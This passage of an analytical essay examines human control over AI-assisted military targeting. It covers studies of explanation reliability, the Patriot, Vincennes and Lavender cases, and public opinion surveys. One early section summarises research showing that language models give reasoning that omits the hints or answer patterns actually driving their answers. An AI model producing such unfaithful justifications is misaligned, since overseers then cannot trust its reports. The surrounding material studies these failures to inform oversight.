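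In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They sometimes used a conjuring trick to hand people the photograph they hadn't chosen. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, many went on to explain a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

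These findings affect how we should interpret what soldiers say about AI advice. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military moral decisions, reports that no participant advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. Those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, for example that fewer people would die. They may have been right about why they agreed, but we would expect the same answers from people whom the robot had influenced without their noticing. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to vary the robot's advice at random and see whether people's decisions changed with it, as Holbrook and colleagues did.

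People sometimes know why they act. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that reports can be accurate when people describe what they are attending to at the time. An officer who writes down why a building is a military target before seeing the software's recommendation provides better evidence of deliberation than one who supplies reasons at an inquiry. Armies therefore have a reason to record officers' reasoning before they see the recommendation.

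Miles Turpin and colleagues ran a version of the stockings experiment on language models, the AI systems that produce text, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave two models multiple-choice questions after some worked examples. In some tests they rearranged the options so that the right answer to every example was the first one. The models then chose the first option more often, even when it was wrong. In their written explanations, the models almost never mentioned the pattern and instead gave ordinary-looking arguments for the wrong answer.

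Later models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, an American AI company, tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and picked out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced both, so the percentages may be out of date.

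Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for models that consistently gave the same answer to both and invented a justification each time. This happened in 13% of pairs for one small model but in only 0.04% for the best performer, again Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So a system that looks almost perfectly consistent when nobody is trying to mislead it can look unreliable when somebody is, which matters in war because an enemy has every reason to plant misleading cues.

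A language model that advises commanders may justify its recommendations in prose, while software can explain an image classifier's output with coloured maps like those the clinicians saw. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simple test of such maps. They scrambled the classifier's internal settings, erasing what it had learned. A map that showed how the classifier reached its output should then have changed completely. With some methods the map hardly changed, so it must have reflected the outlines in the picture more than the workings of the classifier. An operator would have found the map equally convincing before and after the scrambling.

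Explanations can still be useful. A test of this kind can rule out the worst explanation methods before operators use them, and engineers can confirm a suspected cause by changing it. If the classifier stops flagging the farm truck when they remove the pipe, they have good evidence from the experiment, rather than from the system's explanation, that the pipe was responsible.

### When a person only appears to decide

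Error rates from these studies should not be applied to trained crews. Most of the participants were civilians at a screen, and nobody was in danger. Real crews have procedures, colleagues and superiors that may catch a mistake, but they also get tired and frightened. Experimenters make the advice wrong very often because they need mistakes to study, whereas a working system may be right for weeks at a time. That reliability could make real operators more prone to automation bias. An earlier review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more of these errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

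Experiments are better at showing which arrangements leave a person in charge only in name. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, the British defence researchers Boardman and McNeish discuss "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes a human mainly to satisfy a policy and the human has little or no real influence. They list six dimensions of control from earlier NATO work. The first three concern knowledge, since the user must understand the situation, understand the system and be able to predict what it will do. The user also needs the power to act, which requires a free choice between the available actions, the means to change the system's behaviour and enough time to do so. An explanation can improve the user's knowledge but does little for the other three dimensions.

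Holbrook and colleagues' participants could refuse to fire, and the robot told them that the decision was theirs. They could take as long as they liked over the final photograph, but they had no way to check who was on the ground. The study's figures imply that the students' final identification matched the robot's random opinion in about 79% of rounds, but their own first answer in only about 70%. For the online group, the figures are about 83% and 65%. So a veto with no time limit isn't enough for meaningful control if the person has nothing to base a refusal on.

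Deferring to a sensor is arguably also a decision. A commander who trusts a well-tested sensor has judged it reliable, and may be right to rely on it. But that judgement is about the sensor, not the particular person it has picked out. It might satisfy the bounded-attack rule, under which a human authorises an attack within limits, but it wouldn't satisfy the individual-target rule, or anyone who thinks dignity requires somebody to consider each killing. Experiments can't establish whether dignity does require this, but a government that has promised it can use them to check whether its operators are doing it.

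An operator who approves 95% of a system's suggestions may not be checking them, or the system may be right 95% of the time. To find out which, an army could mix suggestions that it knows to be wrong into training exercises, much as airports insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test screeners. If operators approve the false targets about as often as the real ones, their approval doesn't help tell the two apart, however well they can explain it afterwards. The army should run the test with the same screens, workload and time limits that operators would have in war, because they may miss mistakes in ten seconds that they would catch in ten minutes.

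## Investigations of weapons and targeting systems in use

Years before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, operational tests of the US Army's Patriot missile system showed that its software sometimes mistook one kind of flying object for another. Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operator training and battle procedures never covered this problem, and that the soldiers using Patriot still believed it wouldn't make such mistakes. In the first two weeks of the war, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

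Inquiries into cases like this help establish what operators understood beforehand, how long they had to intervene, what they could change, and how well anyone could explain the event afterwards.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system since the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, the guidance was not to use automatic mode. That changed after Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley wrote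 a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of such automation, and he says a member of the team that investigated the 2003 losses told him it had predicted everything.

The first loss was a British Tornado, which a Patriot crew shot down in the early hours of 23 March, local time, as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a symbol on the crew's display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The crew sent a "friend or foe" signal, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

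The British inquiry found many contributing causes. The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile should have been based on the threat from Iraq, but they covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado coming in to land met them. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault its crew didn't know about. The Patriot battery could check for an encrypted identification reply but didn't have the codes loaded for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked information about the wider situation. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery lacked its own links to headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself.

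If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and a crew that waits while a real anti-radiation missile approaches may die. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that American investigators concluded the crew had acted within the rules in "perceived self-defense" and hadn't been negligent.

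An explanation on the screen probably would not have saved the Tornado. If the display had listed the flight path, the heading and the missing reply as reasons for the classification, all three would have been accurate, and they would probably have made the crew more confident in it. The crew needed to know that a friendly jet on its way home could produce the same readings.

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that nobody was hurt. At least some crews now seem to have known that the system could be wrong. A press article in the AI Incident Database quotes a television reporter with a Patriot unit who described operators looking at supposed ballistic missiles and wondering whether each was real or "a figment of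 a computer's imagination".

In response to the loss of the Tornado, commanders had also told the batteries to put their launchers on standby, though they left the system in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until somebody switched a launcher back to ready. Hawley says the commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. In Hawley's account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, which the director either didn't know or forgot under pressure, so the first available launcher fired. While searching for a ballistic missile, the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

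The official summary from US Central Command gives a different account. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it says that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, and that two batteries had each reported an incoming missile, which made everyone more confident. This confidence may have been misplaced. *Machine Failing* explains that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could generate false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second report didn't confirm the first, because both came from the same fault.

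The two accounts describe different failures of control. If Hawley is right, the director didn't understand what his order would do, and a reminder on his screen that "ready" now meant "fire" might have saved White. If the summary is right, the people at headquarters meant to fire but were wrong about what was in the sky. Hawley's account deserves some weight because he led the Army laboratory's study of the incidents, and his team read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system. But some of those documents are classified, so outsiders can't check his account.

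The second look failed partly because it was a response to the previous accident. After the Tornado accident, commanders understood that the system might misclassify an aircraft, so they added a way to keep it from firing. They didn't fix the false tracks, and their safeguard depended on everyone remembering which mode the batteries were in. Operators could still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley attributes that recommendation to hindsight bias. Central Command decided against any punishment.

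After White's death, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence, and the batteries launched no more missiles in that war. But getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile takes to arrive, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Yet those two aircraft made up 18% of its 11 engagements, because there were only nine enemy missiles to engage. (*Machine Failing* gives 25%, but it counts the F-16, at which Patriot never fired.) The invented classifier had the same problem in heavy traffic, where a low error rate still produced many wrong selections. The board also judged that Patriot had certainly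 stopped eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth. If an operator had vetoed every launch, three airmen would have been saved, but all nine missiles would have got through.

The Army later accepted that the system isn't always right and taught crews how to question its classifications. Hawley says similar incidents still happened in tests when events didn't follow the script. He thinks humans are very poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within a minute. He calls a system with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". He thinks operators need to know how the control software works, which is more than Wood asks of a soldier with a radar-hunting missile. Both may be right, since a Patriot crew has to recognise and overrule particular mistakes, while Wood's soldier mainly has to choose where and when to use the missile.

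### Iran Air flight 655

Captain Will Rogers of the *Vincennes*, the American cruiser in Wood's example, had more time than the Patriot crews, and his ship's computers had tracked the target accurately. On 3 July 1988 the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, and flew towards the ship. The airliner was climbing slowly in a civilian corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew* reported that the crew concluded it was flying at fighter speed and descending to attack. Rogers ordered two missiles fired, killing everyone on board.

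Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, according to the Navy's report as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He had nearly four times as long as the crew who shot down the Tornado, but he was also directing a gun battle in which the ship was turning sharply at high speed and one of its guns had jammed.

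In his endorsement of the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the sequence of errors. One operator picked up an identification code that Iranian F-14 fighters used. He had pointed the equipment at the airfield, and it didn't follow the aircraft automatically, so the code may have come from another plane. He announced that the aircraft was an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else disputed the identification. The altitude reports to the captain, Rogers, were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away, when another sailor began wrongly reporting that it was descending. This was 20 to 30 seconds before Rogers decided to fire.

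The Navy's investigators suspected that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" had contributed to his report. *Machine Failing* puts more weight on the ship's combat system, Aegis, whose display didn't indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. To work this out, operators had to compare readings taken at different times, either in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with the company that built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

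A third explanation is that Aegis changed the airliner's track number and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. If so, a sailor who typed in the old number would have correctly read the Navy aircraft's altitude, thinking it was the airliner's.

These explanations would call for different remedies. A crew that sees what it expects to see needs better training or somebody whose job is to disagree. The other two problems need a better display and an alert when a number changes. Accurately explaining how Aegis tracked aircraft would not have fixed any of these problems by itself, although a sailor who knew that numbers could change might have checked. Crowe wrote that Aegis had "performed as designed", but also recommended looking at ways to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

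Crowe doubted that the altitude reports were decisive. The aircraft was flying straight at the ship and hadn't answered repeated warnings, and at that range even a climbing fighter could have attacked. He may be right, but he was defending a fellow naval officer, and he mainly blamed Iran.

This case is awkward for the dignity arguments. Rogers made a decision about that particular target, as the individual-target rule requires, and he considered his reasons for firing, but they were reasons for killing the crew of a fighter. A human decision doesn't protect anyone from human mistakes, and such protection isn't part of the judgement argument. The case also doesn't show that a machine would have done better, because Aegis had the right altitude but wasn't designed to identify types of aircraft.

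### What is left for the operator to do

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that such accidents come from a long-term change in the operator's job. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems worldwide and looked more closely at how people and machines interacted in four systems involved in shoot-downs. Besides the Patriot losses and Iran Air 655, they studied Malaysia Airlines flight 17, which a missile brought down over Ukraine in 2014, and the Ukrainian airliner that Iranian forces shot down near Tehran in 2020.

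Bode and Watts's main finding is that as armed forces handed more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling the systems to passively supervising them. This left people with "minimal but impossibly complex roles", because the machine does most of the tasks but the operator must notice, within seconds, the rare case it gets wrong. At least 89 militaries use air defence systems, and Bode and Watts believe that this use has quietly established a norm that very little human control is appropriate. They fear that the norm will undermine whatever diplomats write about meaningful human control.

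The finding about the operator's job is convincing, partly because Hawley reached much the same conclusion from inside the Army. The claim about a norm is harder to test, because Bode and Watts say it is unspoken. Governments may accept a small human role in missile defence only because nobody can react fast enough to play a larger one, and they may not think the same role appropriate elsewhere. The four detailed studies all concern failures, so they can't be used to estimate how often supervision works. Some of the failures had little to do with delegating decisions. In a report that Canada and Ukraine criticised, Iran mainly blamed the 2020 shoot-down on a crew that hadn't realigned its radar after moving and then fired without permission.

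Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions and what its known weaknesses are, they must understand the situation, and they must be able to scrutinise the machine's decisions rather than over-trust it. They should also be able to abort an attack.

Similar mistakes still happen. In December 2024 a US Navy ship shot down an American Super Hornet over the Red Sea after mistaking it for a Houthi missile, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

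### Software that recommends targets

Lavender, a program that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza, recommends people as targets. An officer formally approves them and somebody else carries out the strike, so Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. On paper, this process satisfies the individual-target rule. There is usually no incoming missile to force a decision within a minute, so if officers have only seconds to review a target, it is because their superiors want targets quickly.

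The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. According to these sources, the army approved its widespread use after a check of several hundred names suggested that it was right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days.

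The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions.

Part of the dispute is about what to call the software, but the two sides also give incompatible accounts of the review. Officers who only check that a target is a man aren't examining him independently. The sources gave detailed accounts that agree on many points, and several of the officers criticised work they had taken part in. But these accounts can't establish how common 20-second reviews were, and no independent investigator has published the approval records that could settle the question.

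If the officers' account is accurate, the people approving targets had a better idea of how often their system failed than the Patriot crews did, because somebody had measured it. But an officer who knows that the error rate is 10% still doesn't know which names are wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch some mistakes, since the sources said the armed groups had no women in their ranks. It couldn't catch mistakes about men, such as flagging a civilian with the same name or phone as a militant. The sources also said the army stopped checking who had died in strikes on junior militants the program had identified, so it couldn't learn much from its errors.

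This may be consistent with *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli military personnel tended to distrust targeting software. An officer may distrust a recommendation and still approve it when commanders demand more targets.

Less is known about the use of AI in the American and Israeli attack on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. In March, the Washington Post reported that the Americans were using the Maven Smart System, which combines Palantir's software with Anthropic's language model Claude, and that the system had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, confirmed that his forces were using AI tools. He said the tools could cut some work from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would always make the final decision on what to strike.

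On the first day, a missile hit a girls' school in Minab, next to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iranian officials reported more than 150 deaths, most of them children. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary American inquiry held US forces responsible and blamed outdated information that still classed the school building as part of the base. The reported findings didn't establish that AI had any role in choosing the target.

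If old information caused the mistake, the case bears on whether explanation is enough, even if no software was involved. A program could have traced its recommendation to the outdated record, and a reviewer who trusted that record would have found nothing wrong. Only a fresh look at the site, which had been a school for years, would have revealed the mistake. It would therefore be useful to know how long reviewers spent on each target and whether they had recent pictures of it. Cooper's assurance that humans decided doesn't answer either question.

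### Drones that complete the final approach

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact. Manufacturers have responded by adding software that lets the drone steer itself for the last part of the flight, typically a few hundred metres or more, after the pilot has found a target on the video feed and locked on to it. In a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, Kateryna Bondar wrote that such guidance can raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%.

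Under the ICRC's test, this doesn't make the drone an autonomous weapon, because a person picked the target. The pilot also saw the vehicle moments earlier, so this fits the judgement argument better than a Harpy's search does. But if jamming has cut the link, the pilot can't call off the attack after locking on, and the drone will hit the vehicle even if a soldier climbs out with his hands up. A shell in flight can't be called off either, and in both cases impact is only seconds away.

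A drone that finds its own targets would be an autonomous weapon. In October 2023, New Scientist reported a Ukrainian developer's statement that its Saker Scout drones had already carried out some attacks without human oversight. Outsiders can't easily verify such claims, because an attack drone usually destroys itself and any record on board, and without a video link there is no footage of what its software selected. Bondar's figures measure how often drones hit something, but are little help in judging how often they hit the wrong thing.

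### Comparing the cases

| Case | Prior understanding | Time to intervene | Power to intervene | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Tests had revealed misclassification, but crews hadn't learned of it | About one minute | Crew could hold fire | Detailed British inquiry |
| Patriot and the F/A-18, 2003 | Commanders knew the system could err; the director may have overlooked its mode | Very short | Launchers on standby; missile could be aborted | Accounts conflict on the order to fire |
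| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Display didn't show climb or descent | 3 minutes 40 seconds for the captain | Captain gave the order | Accurate sensor data; cause of the misreading disputed |
| Lavender, as officers described it | Error rate of about 10% known | About 20 seconds | Officer could reject a target | No checks on many strikes; military disputes the account |
| AI-assisted targeting in Iran, 2026 | Not public | Not public | Humans decide, according to the US commander | Preliminary finding on one strike, with no established link to AI |
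| Ukrainian drones with final guidance | Pilot sees the target before locking on | Until the lock or the loss of the link | Often none after that | Often no recording |

The column on power shows that in most cases, though not in the last row, somebody could have refused, but they usually lacked time or a reason to doubt what they had been told. An organisation may also understand a fault when the people at the controls don't, which the column on understanding doesn't show. *Machine Failing* gives an example from 1991, when a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The system's tracking became less precise the longer its computer ran without a restart. Specialists knew about this and had written a correction, but they hadn't treated it as urgent because they didn't expect soldiers to leave the computer running for so long.

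Failure rates can't be estimated from this table, because armed forces hold inquiries when an airliner is shot down but rarely when an operator correctly decides not to fire. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" between Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft in 1991. If crews prevented some of those accidents, human supervision worked, but such successes leave few records. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether people stop one in ten wrongful attacks or nine in ten.

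Secrecy also limits what outsiders can learn. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and Central Command took 20 months to release a summary on White's death that didn't explain how operators had mistaken a jet for a much faster missile. *Machine Failing* observes that military operators usually staff investigation boards and tend to avoid implicating the officials who bought the system. The 153-page report on Iran Air 655 mentions Captain Rogers more than 70 times but never RCA, which built Aegis. Armies could make the evidence less one-sided by recording the attacks operators refuse, with their reasons, as carefully as the ones they approve.

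## Surveys of the public, soldiers and experts

In 2013, when campaigners were claiming that the public found autonomous weapons repugnant, the American political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed Americans and found that about 55% opposed such weapons. In *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), she reported that soldiers, veterans and people with family in the military were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed. According to the news report *Survey Widespread Opposition Killer Robots* (2013), people who followed the news were also more opposed, so the opposition probably wasn't just due to unfamiliarity with the subject.

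Later polls gave similar results. In a December 2018 Ipsos poll conducted in 26 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons and 22% were in favour, according to Human Rights Watch's *Poll Shows Strong Opposition Killer Robots* (2019). In a 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line", 53% that they would be unaccountable, and 42% that they might malfunction, according to Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka's *Algorithmic Aversion*. The machine-learning researchers surveyed in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) overwhelmingly opposed colleagues' work on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics.

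Simple polls on autonomous weapons make it hard to tell what people object to. Horowitz (2016), in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, points out that such polls mix views about autonomy with views about weapons. A pacifist, for example, counts as an opponent of autonomous weapons even though they would also oppose a soldier with a rifle.

### Nine countries in 2026

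For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked about six military uses of AI, so that they could compare answers about autonomous weapons with answers about other systems. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Respondents rated each use from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate).

Three uses of AI were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three involved lethal force: identifying possible targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention". Within each group, each use gives the machine more of the decision than the one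 before.

The table gives the average ratings. Its last column shows, also on a scale from 1 to 7, how strongly respondents agreed that no machine should decide who lives or dies unless a human is in control.

| Country | Non-lethal uses | Identifies targets | Suggests attacks | Attacks without a human | "Never without human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 5.36 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
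| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Spain | 5.24 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Italy | 5.14 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| France | 5.18 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| United States | 5.12 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |
| Finland | 5.01 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.11 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| United Kingdom | 4.91 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| Average | 5.17 | 5.05 | 4.92 | 4.51 | 6.00 |

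The autonomous weapon came last in every country. On average, its rating was 0.42 points below that of the system that suggests attacks, whereas the non-lethal drones rated only 0.06 points below the evacuation software. So people do care about human control, mainly when the machine can kill. But only British respondents rated the weapon below 4, the middle of the scale. (The paper puts the midpoint at 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

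These ratings are hard to reconcile with the last column. Italians agreed very strongly that machines should never decide on life and death without human control, yet on average they rated a machine that does so as more appropriate than not. One explanation is that people readily agree with a general principle but make exceptions to it. Another is that the item describes a *defence* system that destroys "units", which some respondents may have pictured as tanks or drones instead of people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more principled opposition.

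The average ratings also leave out "cannot assess" answers, which made up about 28.5% of French answers on the six uses and 6.6% of Chinese ones. People with a stronger principled objection to lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none of the uses, so the averages may make the public look somewhat more permissive than it is.

The researchers then examined which attitudes were associated with support for the six uses taken together, holding the other attitudes, age, gender and education constant. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of belief in AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support. The figure was 0.17 for willingness to use military force and 0.10 for confidence in the international order. It was also 0.10 for belief in AI's *risks*, although the researchers had expected that belief to reduce support. Perhaps people who think AI is dangerous don't want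 only their enemies to have it, but a survey taken at one time can't establish this. Trust in the major powers (−0.02) and principled opposition to lethal autonomy (−0.01) had almost no association with support.

Principled opposition mattered more only for the autonomous weapon. People one standard deviation higher in such opposition rated the weapon 0.17 points lower, while the same difference in belief in AI's benefits went with a rating 0.74 points higher. So someone's general opinion of AI predicts their view of an autonomous weapon much better than principled opposition does.

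Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% of the variation in support. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, support was slightly higher among people who distrusted Russia, and in Britain and the United States it was slightly higher among people who trusted the United States. People may understand the questions slightly differently in different languages, so small gaps, such as the one between Taiwan and China, don't mean much.

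In 2018, Ipsos asked people whether they supported or opposed a kind of weapon, and 61% were opposed. In 2026, people judged how appropriate a particular defence system was, after the war in Ukraine had made military drones familiar. The different questions could account for the whole change in responses, so it would be a mistake to conclude from these results that the world has become more tolerant.

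### Fear of error or moral objection

Researchers can try to separate moral objection from fear of error by telling people how accurate the machine is. In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN force preparing to strike a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village. The commander could send a remote-controlled drone, whose pilot chooses the target, or an autonomous drone, whose program chooses it. The researchers randomly varied what participants heard about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then asked which drone the commander should use.

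| What participants heard about the risk | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 61% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | about 66% |

The 7% is the researchers' figure, and the other percentages follow from the odds ratios they report.

When the two drones were equally accurate, about 87% of participants still wanted a human to choose the target. Fear of error can't easily explain this unless participants didn't believe the drones were equally accurate, and some may not have. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who were told nothing about accuracy guessed on average that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets 55% of the time and the remote-controlled one 37%.

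The 87% shows how widespread the preference is but not how strong. If two drones are equally accurate, even a faint preference for a human pilot decides the choice. The third row is a better test of strength, and there most people gave up the human pilot for a modest reduction in the risk to civilians. Increasing the autonomous drone's advantage persuaded few others, and about a third still chose the human pilot. They may have had a moral objection that no accuracy figure could overcome, or may have distrusted the figures. Participants had to pick one of the drones even if they had first answered "neither", so choosing the autonomous drone didn't necessarily mean approving of it.

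Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on moral conviction and on whether their concern is with the weapons' inherent characteristics or with outcomes. If they are right, the third who held out should be the hardest to persuade, even if engineers improve the weapons.

The effect of accuracy also appears outside the United States. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China, and found that information about the risk of hitting the wrong target had similar effects in all four. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall, as they were of most uses in the nine-country study.

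### Whether people mean dignity

The American participants also explained their choices in their own words. Many of those who had heard nothing about risk worried that a program would confuse civilians with insurgents. Some objected on principle. One wrote that if a drone is killing people, "it needs to be done by human hands". Others said that computers have no compassion, or that a human can make "the moral choice not to fire". But nobody used the word "dignity" or complained that the machine would treat people as objects.

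In another survey, 41% of 1,037 Americans said that being killed by a computer program was less ethical than being killed by a drone pilot, but 71% saw no difference in dignity. People who thought it less ethical were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone, but those who thought it less dignified were not.

This weakens the claim that the public rejects these weapons because they violate dignity, but it doesn't count equally against all the dignity arguments. The participant who mentioned the choice not to fire was making the argument about mercy, and the one who wanted human hands was close to the argument about judgement. Ordinary people seem to share some of the philosophers' reasons without using the word "dignity". The argument about objects, which campaigners use most, has the least support in what participants wrote. The comparison was also a hard test for the dignity arguments,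 because the alternative was a pilot far from the battlefield, whom Heyns already considers less respectful than a soldier who is present.

The researchers also tried to measure concern for dignity directly by asking 836 of the participants, a month after the experiment, whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated method of execution would be a worse violation of prisoners' dignity. Those who scored higher were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but the relationship was not statistically significant among participants who had heard that the autonomous drone was more accurate. Some connection was to be expected, because the second question nearly restates the objection to autonomous weapons.

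Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to put dignity first because better technology can't refute the dignity argument. These results suggest better technology could still make it less persuasive. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka recommend combining it with the argument about accidents. Combining them would probably persuade more people, though some of that support might disappear if the machines improved.

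### From polls to the public conscience

Campaigners also use polls to make a legal argument. They argue that the Martens clause protects people under the dictates of public conscience, and that autonomous weapons seem to violate those dictates if most people oppose them. Millar and Moon's *How to Engage the Public* (2015) treats the clause as a reason to consult the public, but warns that a poll's design can bias its results.

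*Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (Horowitz, 2016) used two experiments with Americans to test how firm opposition to autonomous weapons was. Support for developing the weapons rose when people heard that other countries or armed groups were developing them, and support for using them rose when they would protect American troops. In a talk reported in The Colgate Maroon-News (*Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*), Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" once adversaries have the technology. That overstates the finding, since support can rise without everyone's qualms disappearing, but public conscience seems to dictate little about these weapons if it depends on what the enemy is building.

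Carpenter (2016), in *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, questioned whether experiments of this kind measure conscience at all. The objection has some merit, because what people would do when frightened may differ from what they think is right. Many people who think torture is wrong will hesitate if someone describes a captured terrorist and a hidden bomb, but we don't usually conclude that torture is compatible with the public conscience.

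But this reply doesn't work for every poll. A conscientious person ought to consider how many civilians a weapon would kill, so learning that it would kill fewer is different from hearing a frightening story. If most people change their minds when they learn this, their first answer was probably a judgement about accuracy, and campaigners can't present it as opposition to the weapons no matter how accurate they are. Better evidence would come from people who had heard the arguments on both sides, including the one about accuracy, and had time to think about them.

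### What majority disapproval can show

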